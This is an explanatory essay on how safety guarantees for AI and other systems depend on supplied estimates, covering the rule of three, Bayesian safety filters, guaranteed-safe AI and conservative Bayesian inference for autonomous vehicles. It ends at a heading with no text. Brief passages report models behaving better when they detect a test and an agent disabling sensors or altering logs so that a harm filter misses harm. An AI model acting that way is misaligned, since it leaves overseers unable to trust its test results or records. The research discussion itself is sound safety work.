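# Safety guarantees that depend on an estimate someone must supply

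## What is proved and what is supplied in a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee for a machine-learning system is a proved statement that some risk, such as the chance of a crash or a harmful output, stays below a limit. Nearly all such guarantees depend on premises about the world that mathematics cannot establish, for instance that the system will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in testing. A person has to supply these premises, usually as a number based on an estimate. If the number is wrong, the system may be unsafe even though the proof is valid. Statisticians, engineers and AI researchers disagree about where such numbers should come from and how far to rely on them.

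### Three thousand tests without a failure

The simplest guarantee comes from counting. Suppose a developer runs a system through n tests and sees no failure, and let p be the unknown probability that any one test fails. If the tests are independent, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean record improbable, so one can look for the value of p at which it would have only a 5% chance:

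(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For n = 3,000, the limit is 0.001, or one failure in a thousand.

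Doctors used this "rule of three" long before AI researchers did. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths in their series of endoscopic operations, and said it works well for n above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, about one in 174. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight test suites Kaur examined contains.

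The limit can be far above the true rate, and it cannot show which of two systems fails less often if neither failed in testing. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the example of a language model that sometimes writes an insecure comparison of two secret tokens. In about 2,000 runs each, the original model and a version with extra security training typically produced no failures. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped.

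### What the reader must still grant

The derivation assumed that the tests were independent, but software failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, mention a self-driving car that makes a string of mistakes when driving conditions suddenly change, and a program whose first failure corrupts its internal state and makes the next more likely. In tests of language models, clusters arise because authors write many prompts from a few templates. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ, which developers hardly ever publish, is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. With 25 prompts to a cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three thousand prompts then carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from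 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur regards putting the reduced n into the formula as a heuristic, but clustering always makes a clean record easier to get.

The tests must also resemble use. If a system fails only on one kind of input, and that input is almost absent from the tests but very common among real users, the system can pass any number of tests and still fail nearly every time in deployment. Without some premise linking tests to use, the 3/n limit therefore has no bearing on deployment. This case is extreme, and developers do try to get closer to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured. But for one misbehaviour, which they call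 calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and then found 35.2. The users' prompts had changed little, and most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

Some language models can tell a test from ordinary use. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that 24 of 37 open-weight models did so better than chance. If a model also behaves better when it detects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

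Finally, someone or something has to notice the failures. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct runs of AI agents working with medical records and deleted a laboratory check required before an order. The benchmark's grader accepted all 38 altered runs. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes coffee orders. Its automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, because the gate reacted only to technical failures and a few hard-coded checks. Applying the rule of three to the gate's record would have put the defect rate below 3%.

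A grader that catches only a share s of failures weakens the limit on the failure rate p. The rate of flagged failures is s × p, so zero flags in n tests bounds s × p by 3/n and p by 3/(n × s). If the grader catches one failure in five, 3,000 tests with no flags support a limit of 0.5%. A developer can estimate s by comparing the grader with human labels on a small sample, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a test that also allows for the grader's false alarms. This replaces an assumed s with a measured one, but it requires assuming that the grader does as well on the remaining cases as on the labelled ones.

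### Data, tolerances and supplied bounds

A conditional guarantee is a proved statement that risk stays below a limit if stated premises hold. It combines data, tolerances and supplied bounds. The data here are the 3,000 passes. A tolerance is a level of risk that someone decides to accept, such as the failure rate of one in a thousand or the 5% chance of being fooled by a lucky run. A supplied bound is a claim about the world that the proof does not establish, for example that the correlation inside clusters is at most 0.1 or that the grader catches at least a fifth of failures.

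A supplied bound is a factual claim that can be false, so it should be set by people with evidence. A tolerance can be too lax or too strict but not false, and setting it is up to whoever has the authority to accept risk for the people exposed to it, perhaps a regulator or a legislature. If a regulator decides to accept at most one failure in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000, but the regulator's decision can't make those tests resemble use. Confusing the two is dangerous because a developer who treats a bound as a policy setting can relax it until the system passes, and engineers who treat a tolerance as a technical constant end up deciding, without any mandate, how much danger other people should live with.

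What is proved and what is supplied are easiest to confuse when the supplied bound is itself a probability, as in Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, a degree of belief held before seeing the data, and Bayes' theorem turns it into a posterior, the degree of belief afterwards. Suppose an assessor thinks that a system either fails once in 1,000 uses or never fails, and gives each possibility even odds. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the posterior probability of a fault is about 5%. An assessor who began 90% sure of a fault would still put it at 31% after the same tests. The "95%" in the rule of three is therefore not the probability that the system is safe. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that the classical and Bayesian senses of 95% confidence have "radically different meanings",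 although people base decisions on both.

Kaur's rule combines a tolerance and a prior into a single number, τ = 1/(L × O). L is a value judgement about how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one, and O is a claim about the prior odds that the risk is elevated. Release is justified only if a clean test record multiplies those odds by τ or less. With L = 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01, and distinguishing a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate takes 9,204 clean tests. Raising either L to 1,000 or the prior odds to ten to one lowers τ to 0.001 and increases the requirement to about 13,800 tests. An auditor who sees only τ = 0.001 therefore cannot tell whether the developer thought an unsafe release would be especially harmful or thought the model was likely to be unsafe.

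Papers make this worse by using the letter α for both sorts of number. In conformal risk control, a method that sets a threshold from labelled cases, α is a tolerance, the average loss that the user agrees to accept. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) describes it as "user-specified". *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses α for a cutoff that determines which theories of the world a safety filter consults before it lets an AI agent act. Its main bound for changing conditions requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior weight on the true theory. The user may choose δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, but can only estimate the prior weight on the true theory, since nobody knows which theory is true. If δ is 0.05 and the weight is one in 1,000, α has to be below 0.00005, so a user who sets it to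 0.01 because 1% sounds cautious gets no guarantee from this bound.

### Exchangeability, distribution shift and safety cases

Conformal methods replace independence with a weaker premise, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases would not change their joint distribution. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) uses this definition for the calibration data (the labelled cases that set the threshold) and the next case in use. Independent draws from one unchanging source are always exchangeable, but cases from January's users are probably not exchangeable with cases from June's users in a different country.

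A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use. A guarantee can still hold under a shift, with a looser limit, if someone supplies a bound on the shift's size. Suppose that no event's probability differs by more than r between testing and use (a total variation distance of at most r). A failure limit of 0.1% in testing then becomes 0.1% + r in use. If r is one percentage point, the limit is 1.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the supplied number, so running ten times as many tests would barely change it. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies this type of correction to conformal thresholds, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds a similar allowance for a different measure of distance. Both assume that the real shift stays within the stated bound.

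A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It is broader than a theorem and may contain several conditional guarantees or none. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 and that interest in using them for the most capable AI models has grown since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. Early safety cases for AI relied on inability arguments, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Such a claim needs a margin, because the system may be more capable than testers managed to show.

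### What different guarantees need

Some supplied bounds look more technical than a prior or a margin, but that does not make them easier to obtain. The SafeOpt algorithm tunes a machine by trying settings one at a time while avoiding unsafe ones. It infers the safety of an untried setting from its neighbours, so it needs an upper limit on how sharply safety can vary between them. In the theory, this limit is a bound, B, on a norm of the unknown safety function. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) states the theorem in terms of B and a target violation rate, again written α and here zero. The user chooses α but must know B. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that deriving B from realistic prior knowledge appears to be impossible at present, and that an invalid value easily leads to unsafe trials.

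People supply estimates of harm more directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts fill in the parameters of its risk models and compares this to practice in the nuclear industry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave probability distributions for how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years.

| Guarantee or claim | What someone must supply | What happens if the supplied value is too favourable |
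|---|---|---|
| Limit on the probability that an AI agent's next action causes harm | A lower limit on the prior weight of the true theory | The filter may leave out the true theory and underestimate the harm |
| Bayesian confidence that a failure rate is low enough | Prior confidence that the rate already meets a stated goal | The assessor stops testing too early |
| Calibrated threshold that holds under changed conditions | The largest size of the shift between calibration and use | Losses in use exceed the accepted level |
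| Safe tuning of a machine by trial | A smoothness constant for the safety function | The algorithm tries dangerous settings that it has classed as safe |
| Total risk computed from a model of how harm occurs | Expert estimates of probabilities and of the size of the harm | The total comes out too low |
| Inability argument in a safety case | A margin for capability that testing did not draw out | The model can do what the argument rules out |

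The five competing views on how to handle these quantities are to state the prior openly and prove the rest; to claim little and assume the worst about everything else; to replace the estimate with something measurable or controllable; to ask experts for numbers; or to examine the whole argument and the doubts about it. Their supporters disagree on whether the bound can be inferred from data, who can supply a credible one, whether erring on the safe side is enough, and how auditors should use a bound once they have one.

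## First view: state the prior openly and prove the rest

Suppose ten theorists must decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Each has a different theory of how the world works, and all the theories fit the evidence equally well. Exactly one theory is right, but nobody knows which. Nine theorists put the chance of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. The average is 6.9%, so a rule that blocks actions above 10% would allow this one, which would be a serious mistake if the tenth theorist were right. Using the highest estimate avoids this mistake because, with one of the theorists right, the highest estimate cannot be below the true risk.

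Bengio and colleagues use this committee to explain the safety filter they propose for AI agents. Real theories are not equally credible, so the filter ranks them by posterior probability and ignores those that the evidence has discredited. If it ignored none, some theory in a large enough set would always predict disaster, and the agent could never act. But a run of misleading evidence could discredit the true theory. They prove a limit on how likely that is, which depends on the true theory's prior weight. The main attraction of the approach is that the developer states this crucial assumption as a number, so anyone who disputes it can work out what a different number would imply.

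### How far evidence can mislead

The easy case is a stream of independent observations from an unchanging source, where the posterior of the true theory approaches 1. The filter can judge each action by the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate is never below the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. The theorem also seldom applies to an agent, because each action changes what the agent observes next.

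For observations that depend on one another, the proof follows a quantity W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. W rises when the true theory loses credibility. By Bayes' theorem, each new observation multiplies W by

(the committee's probability for the observation) ÷ (the true theory's probability for it)

where the committee's probability is the average over its members, weighted by their current posteriors.

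Suppose a committee has two theories with equal weights. The true theory is that a coin is fair, and the rival is that it lands heads 90% of the time. W starts at 2. Heads lowers the posterior of the true theory to 36% and raises W to 2.8, while tails raises the posterior to 83% and lowers W to 1.2. Because the coin is fair, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the average of W after one flip is 2, its starting value.

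The same happens with any committee. The average over possible next observations weights each ratio by the true theory's probability for that observation. This weight cancels the ratio's denominator and leaves the committee's probability for the observation. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, so W never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale.

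Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance that a process of this kind climbs high. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that never gains value on average. The chance that the price ever reaches 20 times what the buyer paid is at most one in 20, since otherwise buying and waiting would be profitable. In general, the chance that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Because W is inversely proportional to the posterior of the true theory, that posterior never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound holds over the whole run, however long, and the proof does not assume independence.

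### Choosing the cut-off

The filter now needs a rule for discarding theories that is too lenient to discard the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(truth), where P(truth) is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set throughout. Whenever it is in the set,

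true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the set

and this holds for every action at every step. The filter blocks an action if the right-hand side exceeds the accepted limit. That limit and δ are tolerances. P(truth) is a supplied bound, and the developer can safely guess too low but not too high.

If there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start, and δ is 5%, then P(truth) is 1/1,024, or about 0.00098, and α must be below about 0.000049. The filter then discards a theory only after the evidence has cut its probability to less than a twentieth of its starting value.

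Suppose the supplier overstates the prior weight of the truth tenfold, putting it at 0.0098, and sets α just below 0.00049. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure is α divided by the real P(truth), so it rises from 5% to 50%. Nothing in the filter's operation reveals the error, and the developer still reports 5%. With a twentyfold overstatement, the bound reaches 100% and the guarantee is empty. The filter may lose the true theory less often in practice. But Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the posterior of the truth falls about as far as their theorem allows, with the probability it allows, so nobody can improve that step without further assumptions.

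Adding theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but shrinks each theory's share of the prior. With a million equally likely theories, α has to be below 0.00000005. A common prior for an unlimited set of theories gives a weight of 2⁻ⁿ to a theory that takes n bits to write down. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹. A filter with α that small would keep theories that match the true one up to today and predict disaster tomorrow, because the change takes few extra bits and no past observation counts against it. This prior easily meets the condition that the true theory has some weight, but the filter is probably useless. An alternative is to specify only part of the prior and assume the worst about the rest, though that loses some of the precision that makes this theorem attractive.

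### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. The most profitable arms were also the most dangerous, because the bandit exploded and the episode ended if a payout exceeded a threshold. There were 10 arms, each with a random set of features drawn from ten possible ones. A hidden list determined which features paid, and each of the 1,024 possible lists counted as a theory. An arm's payout was the number of its features that paid, plus random noise. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes.

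With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every arm, so the player seldom blew up but earned very little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler filter that takes the average risk over all theories, though sometimes with less reward and more explosions. In this game the theorem gives some assurance only if α is below 1/1,024, so the more permissive settings had no guarantee.

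The researchers also checked how often the filter's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem requires, but the overestimates came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually produced an estimate that was too low. A developer who reported only the overall rate would therefore miss errors on the actions the filter is meant to stop.

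Even a filter that knew the true theory often failed to prevent explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is about 93%. A per-action limit can therefore be much too lax for a whole run, however good the prior.

In the experiment, the hidden list came from the same uniform distribution that the player used as its prior, so the truth was always in the set with the weight the player assumed. The results show how much the player loses by being cautious when P(truth) is known. They don't show how well the filter works when someone has to guess P(truth) and might get it wrong.

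### Guaranteed safe AI

The filter belongs to a broader programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of high-risk systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the Bayesian filter, the weighted theories serve as the world model, the definition of harm as the specification, and the comparison with the limit as the verifier.

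Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing can find some failures but may miss others. They point to bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory. The comparison supports the value of theory, but engineers had a physics of bridges, and nobody has a comparable science of how a general-purpose AI affects society.

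An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For people, who are especially hard to predict, it can specify a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. The researchers also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form engineers can't inspect.

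Proponents' best reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model makes them explicit. A tester who extrapolates from 3,000 clean runs also has a view of how the world works, but may never have written it down. Writing it down lets others criticise it and calculate the consequences of an error. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. The formula is correct, but someone still has to supply ε, because the proof that the plan is safe according to the model does not provide it.

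### When no theory in the set is true

A wrong value for P(truth) weakens the guarantee by a known factor. If the true theory is missing from the set, P(truth) is zero, so no positive α satisfies the condition and there is no guarantee. Even the most pessimistic theory in the set can then be too optimistic.

More data may not help. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and a committee whose members all believe it is biased, some towards heads and the others equally towards tails. If the supposed biases are 60% heads and 60% tails, each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads theory by 1.5. When 55 of 100 tosses are heads, the surplus is 10 and the odds are about 58 to 1, so the committee is 98% sure of a bias that doesn't exist. A surplus of at least 10 heads or 10 tails occurs in more than a third of such runs. As the tosses continue, the committee never settles, but swings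 between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories in the set that are closest to the truth, measured by how well they predict the observations overall. This gives little assurance of safety, because a theory can predict thousands of ordinary events very well and still be badly wrong about a rare event that kills people.

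*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, makes the objection most sharply. Checking that the set contains the truth would mean verifying that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm might arise, which is more or less the safety problem the theorem was supposed to solve. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that everyone relies on assumptions. This is true but does not fully answer the objection, because some assumptions are much stronger than others. The theorem requires a theory that gives the right probability for every observation the agent might make. Extrapolating from test results requires only that the failure rate in use be close to the rate in testing. That assumption can also be false, but it concerns only one number, and people can later check it against incidents.

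The approach is therefore strongest where engineers can list the possibilities with some confidence, such as the ways a known machine can break. For an agent operating freely in the economy, it is hard to believe that one of the listed theories is exactly right, and no value of α makes up for a list that omits the right theory.

### Harm that nobody records

The filter can go wrong even when its set of theories contains the true one, because it learns about harm from records. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in whether the harm variable equals 1 when harm occurs or when someone or something records harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much evidence arrives. If a harmful event goes unrecorded, the data fit the second theory better. The theory about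 real harm then loses credibility, perhaps a great deal, because it correctly predicted harm that the records don't show.

An agent that can disable a sensor or alter a log can use this to defeat the filter, causing harm while leading the filter to classify such actions as harmless. Bengio and colleagues suggest stopping the first attempt. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to remain in the set until the first recording failure. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering as harmful, the filter can then block the agent before it tampers. This defence depends on recognising the first attempt, because the theorem gives no protection after it. It also requires the records to be sound at the start. Recording can also fail without tampering, as it did with the automatic gate for coffee orders.

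### Work on the open problems

Bengio and colleagues list six obstacles to a working filter. The filter may block far too much. Computing the posteriors is generally intractable, and so is searching for the most cautious plausible theory before each action. A complete theory of the world is too large to handle. People need to describe harm in ordinary language. A neural network that estimates the risk will make errors, which an agent might learn to exploit.

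Much of the later work concerns Scientist AI, a system that Yoshua Bengio conceived and the research organisation LawZero is developing. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that today's assistants learn to please their users, whereas the system's central component, the Predictor, should only model the world accurately. LawZero wants to use the system to examine what other AI systems do and block actions that may cause harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the Bayesian basis, a posterior that favours simple theories that fit the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest formal treatment.

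Their Predictor assigns probabilities to individual statements in natural language, so it does not need to write out a complete theory. For a difficult question, a second component proposes a few relevant intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is and averages over the results. If "harm" has several plausible meanings, the estimate includes the uncertainty about which one applies. People still have to decide which harms to guard against, which the researchers call a very difficult question.

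The training data separate facts from claims. If a company said that nobody was hurt, the data record only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to estimate whether anyone was hurt. This should help with false reports about harm. It probably helps less with a disabled sensor, because direct measurements are recorded as facts.

To allow for approximation error, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend a margin. If the Predictor's estimates are within two percentage points of the exact posterior and the limit is 5%, the filter should block at 3%. They leave measuring this error to future work, so for now someone must supply the two-point bound as well.

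The 2026 filter gives the pessimistic committee member no special role. It compares the average estimate of harm if the system releases an answer with the average if it withholds it. In the opening example, it would use roughly the 6.9% rather than the 60%. The researchers therefore have to assume separately that a filter using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment. They point out that many releases that are acceptable individually could together create an unacceptable risk. If the effects added up, 1,000 releases that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000.

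Their main theorem addresses a different worry, that training might produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that systematically underestimates harm. They group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, this bound would be one in a million.

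They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a filter for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem. A single blind spot could cause all 10,000 errors, and if the errors always occurred together, the probability would be 1%. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. But they acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, and that a search for dangerous Predictors can refute a claimed value of R but not confirm it.

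The 2026 theorem no longer needs a number for P(truth), but the truth still matters. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own forecasts, so a hazard missing from those forecasts does not count. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues still require that at least one of the world models the system can express be correct. They argue that this is plausible because the system can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. That makes it less likely that the correct model is missing, but it doesn't ensure that there is enough data to find it. They exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the 2024 filter was designed for mistakes caused by too little data. Nobody has yet combined the two results into one guarantee.

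Researchers have addressed overcaution separately. Some of it is unavoidable, since *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. The 2024 paper suggested using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops a version of this. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior includes worlds in which the reward drops permanently to a large negative number, −L. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, trying something new can gain it little and lose it a great deal. When its expected reward falls to −1 or lower, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted AI. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of a permanent drop is enough to trigger this.

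They prove that the agent will not cause a catastrophe that a program of K bits can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first, provided that L is at least 2 to the power K + C, where C is here a fixed constant of the theory. This result does not use the prior weight of the true environment. The logarithm of that weight does appear in two other limits, one on how far the agent's performance can fall short of its best mentor's and one on how often it calls a mentor because its expected reward is too low. The tenfold overstatement that raised the permitted failure probability from 5% to 50% would raise the limit on such calls by only about half.

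In exchange, the designer has to choose an L large enough for the catastrophes that matter, and the required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe. The designer also has to trust the mentors never to cause a catastrophe. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof is about an agent that is not computable, so engineers could only approximate it. Because the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, it may be unable to achieve anything that its mentors could not.

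## Second view: claim little and assume the worst about the rest

The Bayesian safety filter needs a complete prior, with a weight for every theory. Engineers who assess software for reactors or aircraft face a smaller version of this problem. Their only unknown is the probability that the software fails when it is called on, but a complete prior must still specify how likely each possible value is. Experts find it hard to give even one or two points of such a distribution, according to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Assessors often use a standard curve instead, which makes the calculation easy. This may do no harm if the tests produce plenty of failures to learn from, but if they produce none, the conclusion can depend heavily on the curve's shape, for which nobody had evidence.

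Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Bishop and colleagues introduced, requires the assessor to state only a belief that the evidence supports, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief. CBI finds the one that gives the weakest conclusion after testing, and the assessor claims only that conclusion. If the stated belief and the statistical model of the tests are sound, the claim cannot be too strong, whatever the rest of the prior should have been.

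Part of the motivation came from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Its main protection software was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning was roughly that anyone fairly confident of one in 10,000 could treat the weaker claim of one in 1,000 as certain.

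They asked whether such reasoning is ever sound. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below one in 100,000. The remaining 1% could be the chance that the software always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be just over one in 100, ten times worse than the supposedly cautious figure of one in 1,000. To justify one in 1,000 from belief alone, the expert would have to be slightly more than 99.9% sure of the one-in-100,000 bound. Testing helps a great deal, because software that always fails cannot pass even one test.

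### How one belief becomes a guarantee

Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, the developers' engineering goal. The assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most b, where b > ε. Suppose the system passes n independent tests without a failure. A system with failure rate x does this with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises.

The worst prior follows from asking where each share of belief would do the claim least good. The share θ has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean record gives most credit to the lowest rates, so θ earns the least credit if all of it sits at ε. The remaining 1 − θ has to lie above ε. Any part of it between ε and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above b. Among the rates above b, the lowest explain a clean record best, so the worst place is just above b. Bayes' theorem then gives

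posterior confidence that the rate is at most b ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula is easier to read as odds, where 95% confidence means 19 to 1. The odds in favour of the claim start at θ to 1 − θ, and each clean test multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − b). With b = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, this factor is about 1.0009, so doubling the odds takes about 770 clean tests.

| Prior confidence θ | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence | Guaranteed confidence after 830 clean tests |
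|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,700 | 19% |
| 50% | about 3,300 | 68% |
| 90% | about 830 | 95% |
| 95% | none | 98% |

An assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests, because the conclusion is the same as the prior. One who starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and the 830 tests only slightly more than double them. The rule of three, which uses no prior, requires about 3,000 clean tests for the same b. CBI therefore requires fewer tests only if the assessor starts out more than about 56% confident.

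The third column shows what happens if θ is wrong. An assessor who writes down 90% but has grounds for only 50% will stop after 830 tests and report 95%, when the evidence guarantees only 68%. The clean record is the same whichever θ is justified. Further testing makes the result less sensitive to θ. The breaking value, the θ below which the 95% claim fails, falls from 90% after 830 clean tests to 76% after 2,000 and 56% after 3,000.

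The number of tests required also depends on ε. If the assessor is 90% confident in a rate of 0.0009 instead of 0.0001, the number rises from 830 to about 7,500, because a system at 0.0009 is hard to tell from one at 0.001. No number of clean tests can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is lower than that.

### Road tests for autonomous vehicles

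American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used classical statistics to calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. Waymo, one of the leading developers, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020.

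Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied CBI to the same question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They supposed that a company had aimed to make its vehicle 100 times safer than a human driver. With 90% prior confidence that it had succeeded, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough. With 50% confidence, the company needs 273 million, almost exactly the classical figure, and with 10% it needs 476 million. Being 90% sure instead of 50% sure therefore reduces the requirement by about 200 million miles. To get that reduction, an assessor who wants to show that the vehicle is as safe as a human driver must already be 90% sure that it is 100 times safer.

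A single death changes the calculation because it changes the worst prior. That prior now puts the share θ at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, since an almost perfect vehicle would almost never kill anyone. The assessor therefore also has to supply a lower bound on the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, reasoning that a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. With that bound, their theorem implies that one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

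After many deaths, the floor strongly affects how many miles are required. To claim a rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the RAND method needs about 5 billion miles and CBI about 79 billion, even at 90% prior confidence. If the assessor raised the floor to 10⁻¹², the CBI figure would fall to about 45 billion. A company could therefore avoid 34 billion miles of driving by persuading a regulator that no vehicle can be quite as safe as the first assessor allowed. Setting the floor too high makes the claim too strong, even though raising it looks like a harmless concession.

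If a company redesigns a vehicle after a fatal crash, the old data may no longer apply, as Zhao and colleagues pointed out in their earlier road-testing study. In the 2020 paper, the assessor can carry over some of the old miles by stating how confident they are that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. At 100% confidence, the new version needs no miles of its own. At 99% it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

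The last figure is higher than the 69 million the old version needed to support the same claim, because the old version started with 90% confidence in the engineering goal, whereas the new one starts with only an 80% chance of being no worse than its predecessor. Driving the old version further eventually makes the claim harder to support for the new one, because a very long spotless record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and that the update made it less safe. The same analysis applies to moving a vehicle from one city to another.

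### Why a longer clean record can lower confidence

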